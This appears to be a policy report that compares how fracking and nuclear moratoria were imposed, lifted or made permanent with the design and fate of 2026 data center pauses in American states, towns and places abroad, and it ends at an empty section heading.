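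The Delaware River and its tributaries supply drinking water to more than 13 million people, and the Marcellus Shale extends under the northern part of the river's basin, in Pennsylvania and New York. The governors of four states and a federal representative make up the commission that regulates the basin's water. Local groups were active there from the start. Damascus Citizens for Sustainability, from a rural Pennsylvania township beside the river, was among the organizations that challenged New York's spacing bill in 2008. In 2010 the commission postponed considering shale wells until it could write rules for them. It scheduled a vote for November 2011 on rules that would have allowed drilling, but canceled it after Delaware's governor announced he would vote no.

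Two gas companies, Hess and Newfield, gave up their leases in the Pennsylvania part of the basin in 2013, which angered landowners who wanted drilling. In February 2021 all four governors voted for a ban, and the federal representative abstained.

### Where opposition did not produce a state ban

Colorado's campaigners turned to the state ballot after courts struck down their local bans. Proposition 112, in November 2018, would have kept new wells at least 2,500 feet from homes, schools and other sites such as streams, up from an existing minimum of 500 feet for homes. The measure would not have banned fracking outright, but the state's regulator estimated that it would close 85 percent of Colorado's non-federal land to new wells. That estimate covered only the surface, and companies could still have reached some of the gas beneath by drilling sideways from land still open to wells.

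Hernandez-Arthur recounts that the industry spent tens of millions of dollars against the measure, mostly on warnings about the economy. Jared Polis, the Democrat elected governor that day, had also opposed it. Voters rejected it by about 55 to 45. The local bans in Longmont and Denton had each won close to 60 percent of the vote, but the statewide vote included people in counties where oil and gas paid many of the wages and taxes. The next year, Colorado's campaigners won a stricter drilling law from the legislature, Senate Bill 181, but no ban.

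Pennsylvania had the same shale as New York and some of the same grievances. On New Year's Day 2009 a water well exploded in Dimock, in a county that borders New York, and state investigators later found that methane from nearby gas wells had leaked into local water wells. The company that drilled the gas wells denied responsibility. Dimock appeared in *Gasland* and became a rallying point for New York's movement, but Pennsylvania kept issuing permits. SEJ's *Pennsylvania Governor Bans Fracking in State Forests* reported that Governor Edward Rendell stopped new gas leasing in state forests in 2010. Private land remained open, and companies had drilled more than 10,000 shale wells in the state by the time of the Delaware vote.

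Since 2012, Pennsylvania has also charged companies a fee on each shale well and given most of the proceeds to the counties and towns where they drill. New York had no such arrangement. Cecot cites a study by Robert Cheren that found local governments without extra revenue from fracking were more likely to ban it. She cautions that New York's many town bans probably account for most of that result, so it may reflect other differences between New York and the rest of the country.

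In Ohio, opponents of fracking sometimes lost even local votes. In November 2014, 78 percent of voters in Athens, a university town, approved a ban. On the same day, voters in Youngstown rejected one for the fourth time. Youngstown had lost much of its steel industry, and a new mill there made pipe for gas drilling. A state ban would have needed approval from the legislature, which had already taken control of drilling away from towns, and campaigners never came close to getting it.

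### Why some campaigns won a whole state

| Place | Gas at stake | Industry when the state decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | None known | None | Ban, 2012 |
| New York | Large area of shale, of doubtful value at 2014 prices | Leases, but no high-volume wells | Ban announced, 2014 |
| Maryland | About 1 percent of the Marcellus Shale | No shale wells | Ban, 2017 |
| Washington | No commercial production | None | Ban, 2019 |
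| Delaware basin | Northeastern part of the Marcellus | Companies had given up leases | Ban, 2021 |
| Colorado | Major oil and gas fields | Tens of thousands of wells | Larger setbacks rejected, 2018 |
| Pennsylvania | Much of the most productive Marcellus | More than 10,000 shale wells | No statewide ban |
| Ohio | Large Utica Shale fields | Large and growing | No statewide ban |

Whether a place had a large shale industry separates these cases better than anything else. None of the places that banned fracking had one. The closest comparison is within Pennsylvania, where Governor Tom Wolf voted for the Delaware basin ban while drilling continued in the rest of the state. Both areas had the same governor and state politics in the same year. The basin had no wells, but it also differed in supplying Philadelphia's water. Many states without a shale industry never banned fracking either, so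 the lack of an industry made a ban easier but did not guarantee one.

Landowners who hoped to profit from fracking were much easier to overrule than a working industry. New York landowners had signed leases worth many millions of dollars and formed large coalitions that often kept their own towns from passing bans. But they lost at the state level. They had no wells, payrolls or tax payments to defend, and city and suburban voters far outnumbered them.

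If data centers follow this pattern, states where companies have built little will be the first to adopt permanent statewide bans, and Virginia and Texas will be among the last. That would limit how much construction the bans could stop.

The effect of low gas prices is harder to judge because prices fell during the delay. They don't explain the bans on their own, since Pennsylvania's drillers faced the same national market and produced record amounts of gas in 2014. But lower prices meant that New York gave up much less by banning fracking in 2014 than it would have in 2008. Without the review, companies would probably have drilled in the border counties while prices were high, and the state would then have had an industry to protect. A delay in building data centers may work differently, because demand for them has kept growing and a developer may return with a better offer when a pause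 ends.

Political ambition could explain why some governors supported bans, but not others. Cuomo and Inslee had reason to please Democratic voters, but Wolf could not run for another term when he voted for the Delaware ban. Hogan endorsed Maryland's ban after the House had shown that it could pass one without him. Ambition is also hard to separate from local pressure, because that pressure made bans politically useful. Polis had the opposite incentive in Colorado, where the industry and many voters opposed Proposition 112.

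Grassroots pressure was not enough to win a statewide ban, and it was not always necessary. Colorado and Ohio had strong local campaigns and no ban, while Vermont banned fracking before anyone had tried to drill for shale gas. In New York, Maryland and the Delaware basin, campaigners did not have to stop any operating wells. They mainly kept a temporary halt in place until companies lost interest or politicians changed their minds. With so few cases, nobody can say how much of the result came from the campaigns and how much from falling gas prices. Timing mattered in New York, where the halt began before the first high-volume well was drilled and the industry expected it to last about a year.

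## Which fracking moratoria lasted

New York's ban on fracking has stood for twelve years. Some other governments lifted their halts or let them expire. The table lists fifteen halts that covered a whole state, province, country or river basin, dated from the first pause. Gas figures are in trillion cubic feet (tcf). Americans burn about 33 tcf a year.

| Place | Began | Legal form | Gas at stake | Status in December 2026 | Cause of any change |
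|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2008 | Executive order, then agency findings, then statute | Large, but unprofitable at 2014 prices | In force | None |
| Delaware River basin | 2010 | Commission decision, then regulation | Northeastern part of the Marcellus | In force | None; an attempt in Congress stalled in 2026 |
| France | 2011 | Statute | 137 tcf | In force | None |
| Maryland | 2011 | Executive order, then statute | About 1 percent of the Marcellus | In force | None |
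| Vermont | 2012 | Statute | None known | In force | None |
| Victoria, Australia | 2012 | Government policy, then statute, then constitution | No proven shale gas | In force | None |
| New Brunswick, Canada | 2014 | Regulation under a statute | Possibly large, poorly measured | In force, under review | Trade war and budget deficit |
| Scotland | 2015 | Government policy | Uncertain | In force | None |
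| Washington | 2019 | Statute | No commercial production | In force | None |
| England | 2019 | Ministerial statement | 26 tcf for the whole UK | In force | Lifted for five weeks in 2022, amid record gas prices |
| California | 2024 | Regulation | Small share of the state's oil output | In force | None |
| North Carolina | 2012 | Statute | 1.7 tcf | Ended in 2015 | State finished its drilling rules |
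| Nova Scotia, Canada | 2014 | Statute | About 7 tcf | Lifted in 2025 | U.S. tariff threats and a search for revenue |
| Northern Territory, Australia | 2016 | Government policy | 44 tcf | Lifted in 2018 | Inquiry found the risks manageable |
| Oregon | 2019 | Statute with an end date | Almost none | Expired in January 2025 | Legislature let it lapse |

Eleven of the fifteen moratoria are still in force and four have ended. This count includes only well-documented cases. Pauses that ended quietly attract less attention, so the true survival rate is probably lower.

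The gas estimates are also rough. The figures for France, the United Kingdom and the Northern Territory come from a 2013 survey by the U.S. Energy Information Administration, which estimated how much gas companies could extract with existing technology, whatever the cost. Few companies have drilled to check. The same survey estimated 148 tcf for Poland, where companies drilled about 70 wells, found little gas they could sell at a profit, and left.

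### How England lifted its moratorium and restored it

Britain first paused fracking after the company Cuadrilla set off small earthquakes near Blackpool, in northwest England, in 2011. That pause lasted about a year. Cuadrilla then chose a new site nearby, at Preston New Road. Lancashire's county council refused permission in 2015, but the national government overruled it the next year.

Fracking began at Preston New Road in October 2018. The rules required Cuadrilla to stop for 18 hours whenever a tremor reached magnitude 0.5. In August 2019 the site produced a magnitude 2.9 tremor that people felt across the area.

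The industry's regulator then concluded that nobody could accurately predict the probability of such tremors, according to *Government ends support for fracking*, the UK government's press release announcing the halt that November. The regulator also could not rule out larger tremors that would cause unacceptable damage (LSE, *What are the potential reserves of shale gas in the UK?*). Andrea Leadsom, the energy secretary, declared a presumption against further fracking consents "until compelling new evidence" addressed the problem, as quoted by Drill or Drop (2022), a news site that covers onshore drilling in Britain. Parliament did not have to vote on the statement because it only changed how ministers would use a power they already had. The governing Conservatives also put the moratorium in their manifesto for the election five weeks later.

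On September 22, 2022, sixteen days after Liz Truss became prime minister, her government lifted the moratorium as part of a push for energy security, as S&P Global's *UK lifts moratorium on shale gas fracking* (2022) reported. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven gas prices to records. The same day, the government published a British Geological Survey review that found that forecasting large tremors remained a scientific challenge. The government therefore lacked the new evidence Leadsom had asked for, but it argued that the country should accept more risk and disturbance in the national interest.

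Many Conservative members of Parliament (MPs) had campaigned on the 2019 manifesto. On October 19 the opposition Labour Party forced a vote on whether to make time for a bill to ban fracking, and Conservative managers ordered their own MPs to vote against it. The government won, and colleagues reportedly manhandled reluctant MPs through the voting lobby. Truss resigned the next day. Her tax plans, which had caused turmoil in financial markets, did far more to bring her down than fracking.

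Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium on his second day in office. When asked in Parliament about the 2019 pledge, he said he stood by it, according to S&P Global's *UK to reinstate de facto gas fracking ban* (2022). Shapps, the new business secretary, called this a return to a "precautionary approach" in his formal announcement, *2022 Statement on Shale Gas Exploration* (2022). Nobody had fracked a well in the five weeks between the two decisions.

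In *UK Government Reimposes Moratorium on Hydraulic Fracturing in England*, Cuadrilla protested that the reversal had no rational scientific justification and that local people would lose a share of the proceeds worth hundreds of millions of pounds for each producing site. The company was right that the science had not changed since September 2022, but it had changed little between 2019 and then either, so new evidence about earthquakes explains neither the lifting of the moratorium nor its return.

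### What England's permanent ban would cover

Labour won the 2024 election on a promise to ban fracking permanently. In November 2025 it decided to legislate against new onshore oil and gas licenses in England (Drill or Drop, 2025). The measure is part of the Energy Independence Bill, which ministers introduced on November 4, 2026. Parliament had not passed the bill by November 24, when the fact-checking charity Full Fact last updated its tracker, *Is the government on track to pass an Energy Independence Act?* (2024).

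In June 2026 the energy minister Lord Whitehead told Parliament that the bill would end new licenses, while the "effective moratorium" would continue to apply to existing ones (Parallel Parliament, *Fracking*, 2026). On that description, a later government would need a new law to license fracking in new areas, but it could allow fracking under an existing license by changing its policy, as Truss did. Press coverage has described the bill more broadly, as a permanent block on fracking. For example, *North Sea license and onshore fracking bans to be enshrined* (Cooper, 2026) reported that the bill would write the ban into law.

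Friends of the Earth's *Tell the Prime Minister to make the fracking ban permanent*, a petition with about 30,000 signatures, argues that any future government could easily end the pause because it is not in law. This matters because Reform UK, a right-wing party led by Nigel Farage, wants to develop shale gas.

The moratorium also applies only when a company injects more than 1,000 cubic meters of fluid in a single stage or 10,000 in total, as Drill or Drop's *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026) explains. The total limit is about 2.6 million gallons, nearly nine times the 300,000 gallons at which New York's ban begins. Companies want to use smaller treatments at three English sites. In September 2026, ministers refused to ban these treatments, saying they fracture rock only close to the well and that no clear evidence links them to tremors people can feel. Alison Hume,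 the Labour MP for one of the three areas, replied that residents would get the same drilling rigs, gas flares and truck traffic whatever the volume.

### How Nova Scotia ended its ban

Nova Scotia's ban began with an expert review. In August 2014 a panel led by David Wheeler, a university president, advised the province not to allow fracking until it had done more research and local communities had agreed. The Liberal government went further, and that autumn the legislature banned high-volume fracking in shale, except for research.

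In 2021 the Progressive Conservatives, led by Tim Houston, defeated the Liberals. The ban was durable enough to survive the change of government. Houston left it in place throughout his first term and won a larger majority in November 2024.

Two months later, with Donald Trump threatening tariffs on Canadian goods, Houston told his party that the province could no longer refuse whole industries. In February 2025 his government, which had a secure majority, introduced a bill to lift the bans on fracking and uranium mining. The bill passed about five weeks later, in late March, ending a fracking ban that had been law for ten years.

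Khan (2026), in *We're looking to increase our GDP*, reported that Nova Scotia's motive for the repeal was revenue, not energy independence. In 2025 the province put up C$30 million for a research program at Dalhousie University to help pay for exploratory drilling. Even with the government offering to share the cost, companies were still at the bidding stage 20 months after the repeal. By December 1, 2026, four had submitted bids under a provincial program that could lead to fracking, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More companies in Nova Scotia showing interest in fracking* (2026).

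Neighboring New Brunswick may follow. Its Liberal government halted fracking in 2014, a year after police and members of the Elsipogtog First Nation clashed over shale gas exploration. Premier Susan Holt, also a Liberal, still supported the moratorium in 2025. In August 2026 she ordered a review of it and said the trade war had strengthened her belief that the province needed a more stable economy (Ridder, 2026, *N.B. to review ban on fracking amid U.S. tariffs, premier says*). She said the review did not guarantee a return to widespread drilling. The review is due to take five months, according to Global News' *New Brunswick to review lifting natural gas moratorium* (2026), so it would end in early 2027. NB Media Co-op's *To frack or not to frack?* (2026), which calls the review a betrayal of past promises, reports that the government also cited a C$1.7 billion deficit.

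### The bans in France and Victoria

France banned fracking faster than any other country in the table. In 2010 the government quietly granted exploration permits in the south to companies including Total and Schuepbach Energy. Residents found out around the end of that year, and large protests followed in the Ardèche and on the Larzac plateau, two rural areas with a long history of activism. A conservative majority in parliament passed the ban in July 2011, less than a year before national elections. Companies had two months to tell the state how they planned to drill, and those that intended to frack lost their permits.

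Schuepbach argued in court that the law violated its rights, but France's Constitutional Council upheld the law in October 2013. The ban has since survived changes of power in 2012 and 2017, as well as the 2022 gas price shock. France gave up a large estimated gas resource, but it makes most of its electricity from nuclear power, so it needed the gas less than many of its neighbors. It also imports liquefied gas from the United States, much of it from fracked wells.

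Victoria's ban also grew out of local campaigns. Dozens of farming communities in the Australian state declared themselves "gasfield free", and a conservative state government paused fracking in 2012. A Labor government banned it permanently by statute in 2017 and added the ban to the state constitution in 2021. Repeal now requires the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house of parliament.

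That protection may be weaker than it looks. Under Australia's federal law, a state parliament can bind its successors to a special voting procedure only for laws about the parliament's own constitution, powers or procedure, and a court might decide that a drilling ban is not such a law. No government has tested this, and Victoria has had little reason to, because its geologists have found no proven reserves of shale gas. In 2021, the year of the amendment, the state allowed conventional onshore drilling to resume and kept the ban only on fracking, which was unlikely to produce much gas there.

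### Why some halts outlasted others

Whether a halt had an end date mattered more than whether it was a statute. Supporters of a halt with an end date have to win another vote to keep it, while opponents of a halt without one have to persuade the government to lift it. Oregon's House voted in 2019 for a ten-year moratorium, but the Senate cut it to five. The state has only one small commercial gas field, so nobody was waiting to drill, but the moratorium still expired on January 2, 2025, because legislators didn't renew it.

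North Carolina's legislature meant its moratorium to be temporary. Before 2012, a ban on horizontal drilling had kept shale companies out of the state. That year a Republican legislature legalized fracking but withheld permits until a commission had written rules. It overrode the governor's veto by one vote, which Becky Carney, an opponent of fracking, cast by pressing the wrong button. Permits became available in March 2015, but the state had less gas than the country uses in three weeks, and no shale industry developed.

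Most data center pauses resemble North Carolina's fracking moratorium more than Vermont's ban, because they have end dates and give officials time to write rules. A temporary pause can still be followed by a permanent ban, as in Maryland, where campaigners won one before the state's two-year moratorium ran out.

A statute offers some protection when the government's majority is unreliable. Nova Scotia's government could count on its members, so the law delayed it by only a few weeks. If England's moratorium had been a statute, Truss might have failed to lift it, because she would have needed the House of Commons to vote for fracking when many Conservatives were reluctant even to vote against a ban. Labour's bill would create that obstacle only for new licenses.

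The value of the gas explains much of the rest. In the Northern Territory, an inquiry led by the judge Rachel Pepper made 135 recommendations and concluded, as Maryland's study had, that strict rules could make the risks acceptable. Maryland had little gas to give up and banned fracking anyway. The Northern Territory had the Beetaloo Basin, one of Australia's largest shale gas prospects. Its Labor government lifted its own moratorium three weeks after the inquiry's final report in 2018, but kept fracking out of about half of the territory, some of which had no gas. Companies have since fracked exploration wells in the Beetaloo.

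Many of the other lasting bans, including those in Vermont, Washington and Victoria, also cover places with little gas. Governments that have recently moved toward bans are in a similar position. A Northern Ireland Assembly research paper on a 2026 bill against onshore drilling cites consultants who expected modest economic benefits even from heavy drilling. In Tasmania, an Australian state with no onshore gas industry, another 2026 bill would ban fracking except for geothermal energy, according to a fact sheet on the Parliament of Tasmania's *Mineral Resources Legislation (Ban on Fracking) Bill 2026* (2026). Bans like these provide little evidence about whether a government would keep one that cost it a great deal.

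France is the strongest evidence that a costly ban can last, followed by New York. But the cost of France's ban is uncertain, because its shale might have produced less gas than expected, as Poland's did. Bans do not always last where there is little gas. Oregon and North Carolina ended theirs even though they had the least to gain from doing so.

Five American places banned fracking before they had a shale industry, and the others in the table had no large one when their halts began, so the table cannot show whether a ban would survive in a place with a large shale industry. California, with its century-old oil industry, comes closest. Its regulators had already stopped approving fracking permits before a rule ended them in October 2024. By then fracking accounted for a small part of the state's oil output, and companies could still produce oil in other ways.

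Landowners can keep pressing for repeal even after companies leave. In July 2026 the pro-drilling newsletter Marcellus Drilling News predicted in *Congress Close to Overturning DRBC Ban on Watershed Fracking* (2026) that supporters would free landowners in two Pennsylvania counties from the Delaware basin's ban by amending a federal water projects bill. Two days later the newsletter's *Republicans Caved* (2026) reported that nobody had offered the amendment in committee.

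Changes of party have been a poor predictor of reversals. The Conservatives imposed, lifted and restored England's moratorium. Labor imposed and lifted the one in the Northern Territory, and New Brunswick's Liberals are reviewing a halt that their own party introduced. In Nova Scotia, the Progressive Conservatives ended a Liberal ban, but only in their second term. The American bans have faced an easier test, because none of the four states with a statutory ban has since had a Republican governor and legislature at the same time.

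The trade war has done more to undo fracking bans than high gas prices did. Twelve of the fifteen halts were in force when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and despite high gas prices, only England's was lifted that year, for five weeks. Of the two Canadian provinces in the table, one has repealed its ban and the other is reconsidering. Both governments wanted revenue and a stronger economy, which a new industry could bring whatever the price of gas. Data centers can appeal to governments for the same reason, since they bring construction work and a large tax base. A state that bans them in a good year may reconsider when it has a deficit to close.

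### State moratoria on nuclear plants

American states' restrictions on new nuclear power plants are older than the fracking bans. California's dates from 1976 and bars new plants until the federal government has approved a way to dispose of their waste. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1983, and it remains in force. More than a dozen states adopted similar limits, most of them in the 1970s and 1980s, but for three decades these had little effect because utilities ordered almost no new reactors. Wisconsin repealed its restrictions in 2016 and Kentucky in 2017, each after more than 30 years. Montana followed in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Supporters of repeal in these states mostly argued that nuclear plants could replace aging coal plants and supply steady power without carbon emissions. Illinois, which has more reactors than any other state, had barred new ones since 1987. It allowed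 small reactors again in a law passed in 2023 and large ones in January 2026, when the state expected electricity demand to rise sharply, partly because of data centers. The nuclear restrictions lasted for decades while few companies wanted to build, and several were repealed once demand returned. Opponents of data centers are trying to impose limits while demand is already high.

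## How data center pauses are written and how they end

Most data center pauses have an end date. When one runs out, officials can extend it, replace it with permanent rules or a ban, or start approving projects again. Few American pauses have reached that point. Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin stopped new data centers several years earlier, so their later decisions are already on record.

### The parts of a pause

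In March 2026, after residents learned of plans for a large data center, the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, unanimously approved a 180-day pause. According to Miklian, the pause covered new applications for facilities of 20 megawatts or more, and officials meant to use the time to set conditions with public input. Two projects already in permitting could continue under the old rules.

As is usual, Birmingham's pause sets a size threshold and a length, exempts projects under way, and gives officials a task to complete before it ends. State measures vary most in threshold and length. McGuireWoods' *Maine's Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026) describes bills in about ten states, and the table includes two of them.

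| Measure | Size covered | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham ordinance | 20 MW and above | 180 days | Adopted, March 2026 |
| Maine bill | Above 20 MW | Until November 2027 | Vetoed, April 2026 |
| New York bill | Above 20 MW | One year | Passed, June 2026; not signed |
| New York executive order | 50 MW and above | One year | In force until July 2027 |
| Texas order on grid connections | Any data center seeking a connection | Until the state finishes an audit | Issued, August 2026 |
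| Vermont bill | AI data centers above 100 MW | Until July 2030 | Not enacted |
| Oklahoma bill | 100 MW and above | Several years | Not enacted |

The largest AI training sites draw hundreds of megawatts, so every threshold in the table would cover them. The lower thresholds would also cover mid-sized sites that serve ordinary business computing. A developer can try to stay under a threshold by promising to run a site at less than full power. New York's order prevents this by covering any facility that "consume[s] or can consume" 50 megawatts, according to a note by the law firm Linklaters.

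Officials also choose which approval to withhold. Birmingham stopped taking applications, New York suspended state environmental permits, and Texas held up grid connections. A developer can still collect the other approvals, buy land and negotiate with a town in the meantime, so it can be ready to build when the pause ends.

Exemptions protect a city from lawsuits over vested rights, but they often let through the project that started the dispute. Birmingham exempted two projects, an expansion by the data center company DC Blox and an "AI factory" planned by Nebius, which rents out AI computing. Independence, Missouri, paused new data centers and battery storage sites but exempted another Nebius project that was already under review. In both cities, the pause gave residents who wanted to stop the exempted projects a say only over later ones.

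The study requirement gives officials a reason for the pause that they can defend in court. Imperial County, California, relied on an emergency ordinance, which requires a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. The developer of what would be the state's largest data center is challenging the ordinance, arguing that community opposition alone doesn't meet that standard. At a July 2026 hearing, the judge pressed the county to identify the irreparable harm behind its pause, according to WilmerHale.

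A pause can also end with an event instead of a date. A Minnesota bill would have halted permits until a year after the state's utility commission published a report, and Senator Sanders's federal bill would halt construction until Congress passes AI safety laws. Such a pause can run much longer than expected, as New York's fracking review did. It can also end early if the government that imposed it decides the event has happened.

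### How local pauses have ended so far

Of the 603 local restrictions in Miklian's data, 502 were active in October 2026. Officials had extended another 46, replaced 30, let 19 expire and rescinded 6. The 83 percent still active are weak evidence that the restrictions will last, because local governments adopted most of them in 2026, and a one-year pause adopted that year runs until 2027. The total also includes bans and permanent zoning rules, which have no end date.

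The other 101 give a better idea of what officials do. Officials extended nearly half of them, which made those restrictions last longer but postponed the decision about what should follow, and replaced three in ten. The counts do not separate pauses replaced by bans from pauses replaced by permit conditions, the difference that would matter most to a developer. These 101 are also mostly the earliest or shortest restrictions, so later ones may end differently. Some pauses that lapsed quietly may still be listed as active, since the compilers had many records left to recheck.

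WilmerHale says many local governments rescind a pause or let it lapse once they have permanent standards in place, such as noise limits and minimum distances from houses. It advises developers that those standards may matter more than the pause. Hill County, Texas, for example, replaced its pause with a checklist, and the developer then dropped its lawsuit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees.

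Permanent rules can also be strict. Longmont, the Colorado city that lost its fracking ban in court, has capped data centers' energy use at 5 percent of the regional grid's capacity, according to McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation*. Most local rules limit each project separately, but Longmont's cap covers all data centers combined, so each one built would leave less capacity for the next.

### Maine's vetoed pause

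Maine's legislature was the first in the country to pass a statewide pause on large data centers. The bill would also have paid for a council to study their effects on the grid, electricity rates and the environment. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on April 24, 2026, because it did not exempt a $550 million data center planned for Jay, a town whose paper mill closed in 2023. The legislature failed to override the veto.

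Mills supported some of the bill's aims. She later signed a law that bars data centers from state business development tax incentives, and she created an advisory council by executive order to develop a long-term policy. Maine is therefore studying the issue without a pause, and developers can keep applying while the council works. An exemption like Birmingham's might have saved the bill, and the campaign would have had to allow only one project.

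Mills leaves office in January 2027, so the next legislature could send a similar bill to a different governor. Whether it tries may depend on the council's recommendations, which could give legislators a reason to pause construction or conditions that make a pause look unnecessary.

### New York's order and the bill it sidestepped

New York's legislature passed its one-year pause on June 4, 2026, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would also require utilities to create a separate class of service for large data centers, set energy efficiency goals for them, and provide benefits for their host communities.

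On July 14, Governor Hochul signed Executive Order 62 instead, the first statewide moratorium on large data centers to take effect. It suspends only discretionary environmental permits, meaning those that officials may refuse on their own judgment. During the year, the state's Department of Public Service will study how data centers affect energy demand, water and air quality. It will also write a framework to guide towns negotiating with developers over local hiring, infrastructure and direct payments.

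Hochul's order is weaker than the bill because it leaves out sites between 20 and 50 megawatts and because a governor can change or withdraw it without a vote. The framework also suggests that she expects to let developers build when the year is over, since towns would otherwise not need advice on negotiating with them.

The bill was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision on September 2 (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*, expected her to veto it by the end of the year. Both houses passed it with just over the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but New York's legislature rarely overrides vetoes. The legislature's term also ends on December 31, so after a late veto, supporters would probably have to start again in 2027.

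The review that led to New York's fracking ban had no deadline. Executive Order 62 runs for a year, so if the study is late, the pause will continue only if a governor renews it. Data center developers are also less likely than gas companies were to lose interest while they wait. According to Linklaters, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to New York's grid as of May 2026, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025. Many of these projects will never be built, but the requests together equal more than a third of the state's peak summer demand.

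### Texas's order and the election

Governor Greg Abbott's order of August 3, 2026 looked much broader. Abbott, a Republican, told the state's utility commission and its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to audit every data center proposed for connection to the grid. No project could be approved until the audits were finished.

The audit was narrower than the order suggested and changed less. Companies had filed more than 1,800 requests for large connections, 90 percent of them for data centers, and ERCOT had already decided to study them in batches. Officials limited the audit to the 250 to 300 projects in the first batch (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Those projects would need about 200 gigawatts, more than twice the record demand on the Texas grid. ERCOT had planned to spot-check them anyway, and the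 order mostly moved the checks earlier. ERCOT expected to finish by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

On September 21, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, which cover air pollution and stormwater runoff from construction sites. In October, two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that the state was still approving some construction permits for data centers. The state's environmental agency then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper.

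Abbott lost the election on November 3 to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Ten days later, his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information about the effects on communities, and the agency resumed reviewing permits, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). ERCOT had heard from 93 percent of the 465 projects it questioned, but its findings were not due until December 10. Public Citizen called on the agency's commissioners to resign, arguing that they were issuing permits without showing how the findings would affect those permits.

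The pause on environmental permits lasted less than eight weeks and ended without new conditions. Abbott had told the agency to wait until ERCOT completed its review, but his office then decided that collecting the answers was enough. The end of the connection pause also depends on when the state considers the audit complete. Hinojosa takes office in January 2027, the month the legislature convenes, and could order a new pause. A new pause would not undo permits that companies had already received, and those companies might by then have vested rights.

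In Virginia, the other leading market, the legislature defeated a bill in 2026 that would have delayed final local approvals until the backlog of grid connections cleared, or until July 2028. DCD reported in September that Loudoun County's board had voted to pause new data center applications, although the county had earlier concluded that it lacked the authority to do so. A developer who sued would probably cite the 1975 ruling against neighboring Fairfax County's freeze.

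### Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, without a formal announcement. The country has little land and generates nearly all its electricity from imported gas. By 2020, data centers used about 7 percent of that electricity. The government had approved 14 data centers on state land in about five years, with a combined capacity of roughly 770 megawatts.

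Singapore lifted the pause in January 2022, but it still limits new capacity and makes companies compete for it. In the first competition, applicants had to meet strict limits on the power they used for cooling and other overhead. More than 20 applied. In July 2023 the government awarded about 80 megawatts to four of them, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That was about a tenth of what it had approved in the five years. In 2024 officials promised at least 300 megawatts more, and in December 2025 they opened a second competition for at least 200 megawatts.

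Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer announced a one-year pause in July 2019 because data centers were taking up scarce land and grid capacity. A year later, Amsterdam replaced it with permanent rules that limited new data centers to designated areas, set an efficiency standard for them, and capped growth at 670 megavolt-amperes (roughly the same number of megawatts) until 2030. The region's commercial data center capacity still grew from somewhat under 400 megawatts at the end of 2019 to more than 500 by 2023, partly because companies finished projects that officials had approved before the pause.

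The Dutch rules then became stricter. In February 2022 the national government paused the largest data centers for nine months, after a public outcry over Meta's plan for a huge site on farmland at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. Meta dropped the plan that year, and the government made the restriction permanent everywhere except in two northern municipalities. In 2025, with the grid still short of capacity, Amsterdam said it would accept no new data centers or expansions beyond those already approved. Over six years, the city had moved from a pause to conditions to something close to a ban.

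Ireland restricted new data centers in Dublin through grid connections, without declaring a moratorium. In November 2021 the energy regulator told the grid operator, EirGrid, to judge new data centers by whether they were in an area short of electricity, could generate their own power, and could cut their demand when the grid was strained. EirGrid then indicated that it would probably connect no new data centers in the Dublin area until 2028. In 2022 South Dublin's council voted to exclude data centers from its development plan, but the national government overruled it.

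Data centers kept growing under these limits because companies with existing contracts could connect new buildings and draw more power at old ones. Data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, and their consumption rose by about three-quarters, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the informal halt with a national policy. A new data center must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its full demand, and must eventually meet 80 percent of its annual use with new Irish renewable power. It is too early to know how many companies will build on those terms.

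### Bans, conditions or renewed building

Officials in all three places abroad first replaced the pause with conditions. They wanted data centers in general but lacked the power or land for more, so they looked for terms on which some could go ahead. The Dutch pause on the largest sites, the one that followed a public outcry, came closer to ending in a ban. That is only one case, but it resembles the American disputes more than Singapore's does, because most American pauses began with neighbors who did not want the building at all.

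American towns will therefore probably turn more of their pauses into bans than governments abroad did. Monterey Park already has, and restrictions won nearly everywhere they were on the ballot in November. Ohio campaigners may ask voters in 2027 to ban data centers of 25 megawatts or more statewide, according to McGuireWoods.

State governments seem more likely to settle on conditions. They collect more of the taxes than a town's neighbors do, and they hear from utilities, unions and landowners as well as opponents. The fracking halts in New York, Maryland and the Delaware basin became bans after companies had left or before they had built anything. A state that pauses data centers in 2026 will usually have companies waiting to build when the pause ends, and perhaps a budget that counts on the revenue. A state could also extend its pause if opposition stays strong, as it has in New York's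 legislature.

None of the three foreign pauses stopped growth while it was in force. A pause on new approvals mainly affects data centers that would have opened several years later, so a one-year pause may have little effect if companies use the time to prepare. Singapore's pause lasted more than two years, and the government then rationed new approvals. The rationing probably limited construction more than the pause did.

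Some states may skip the pause and impose the conditions directly. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, did this in August 2026 with an order covering data centers above 25 megawatts. Developers must pay the full cost of the power plants and grid upgrades they need. They must also get a share of their power from clean sources that can run on demand, rising from 10 percent in 2027 to 32 percent by 2035. The order also requires local approval before any state permit, which McGuireWoods thinks may work as a moratorium in many parts of the state. This rule has no end date, so opponents there would not have to win a vote to extend it.

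## Whether blocked projects are cancelled or moved

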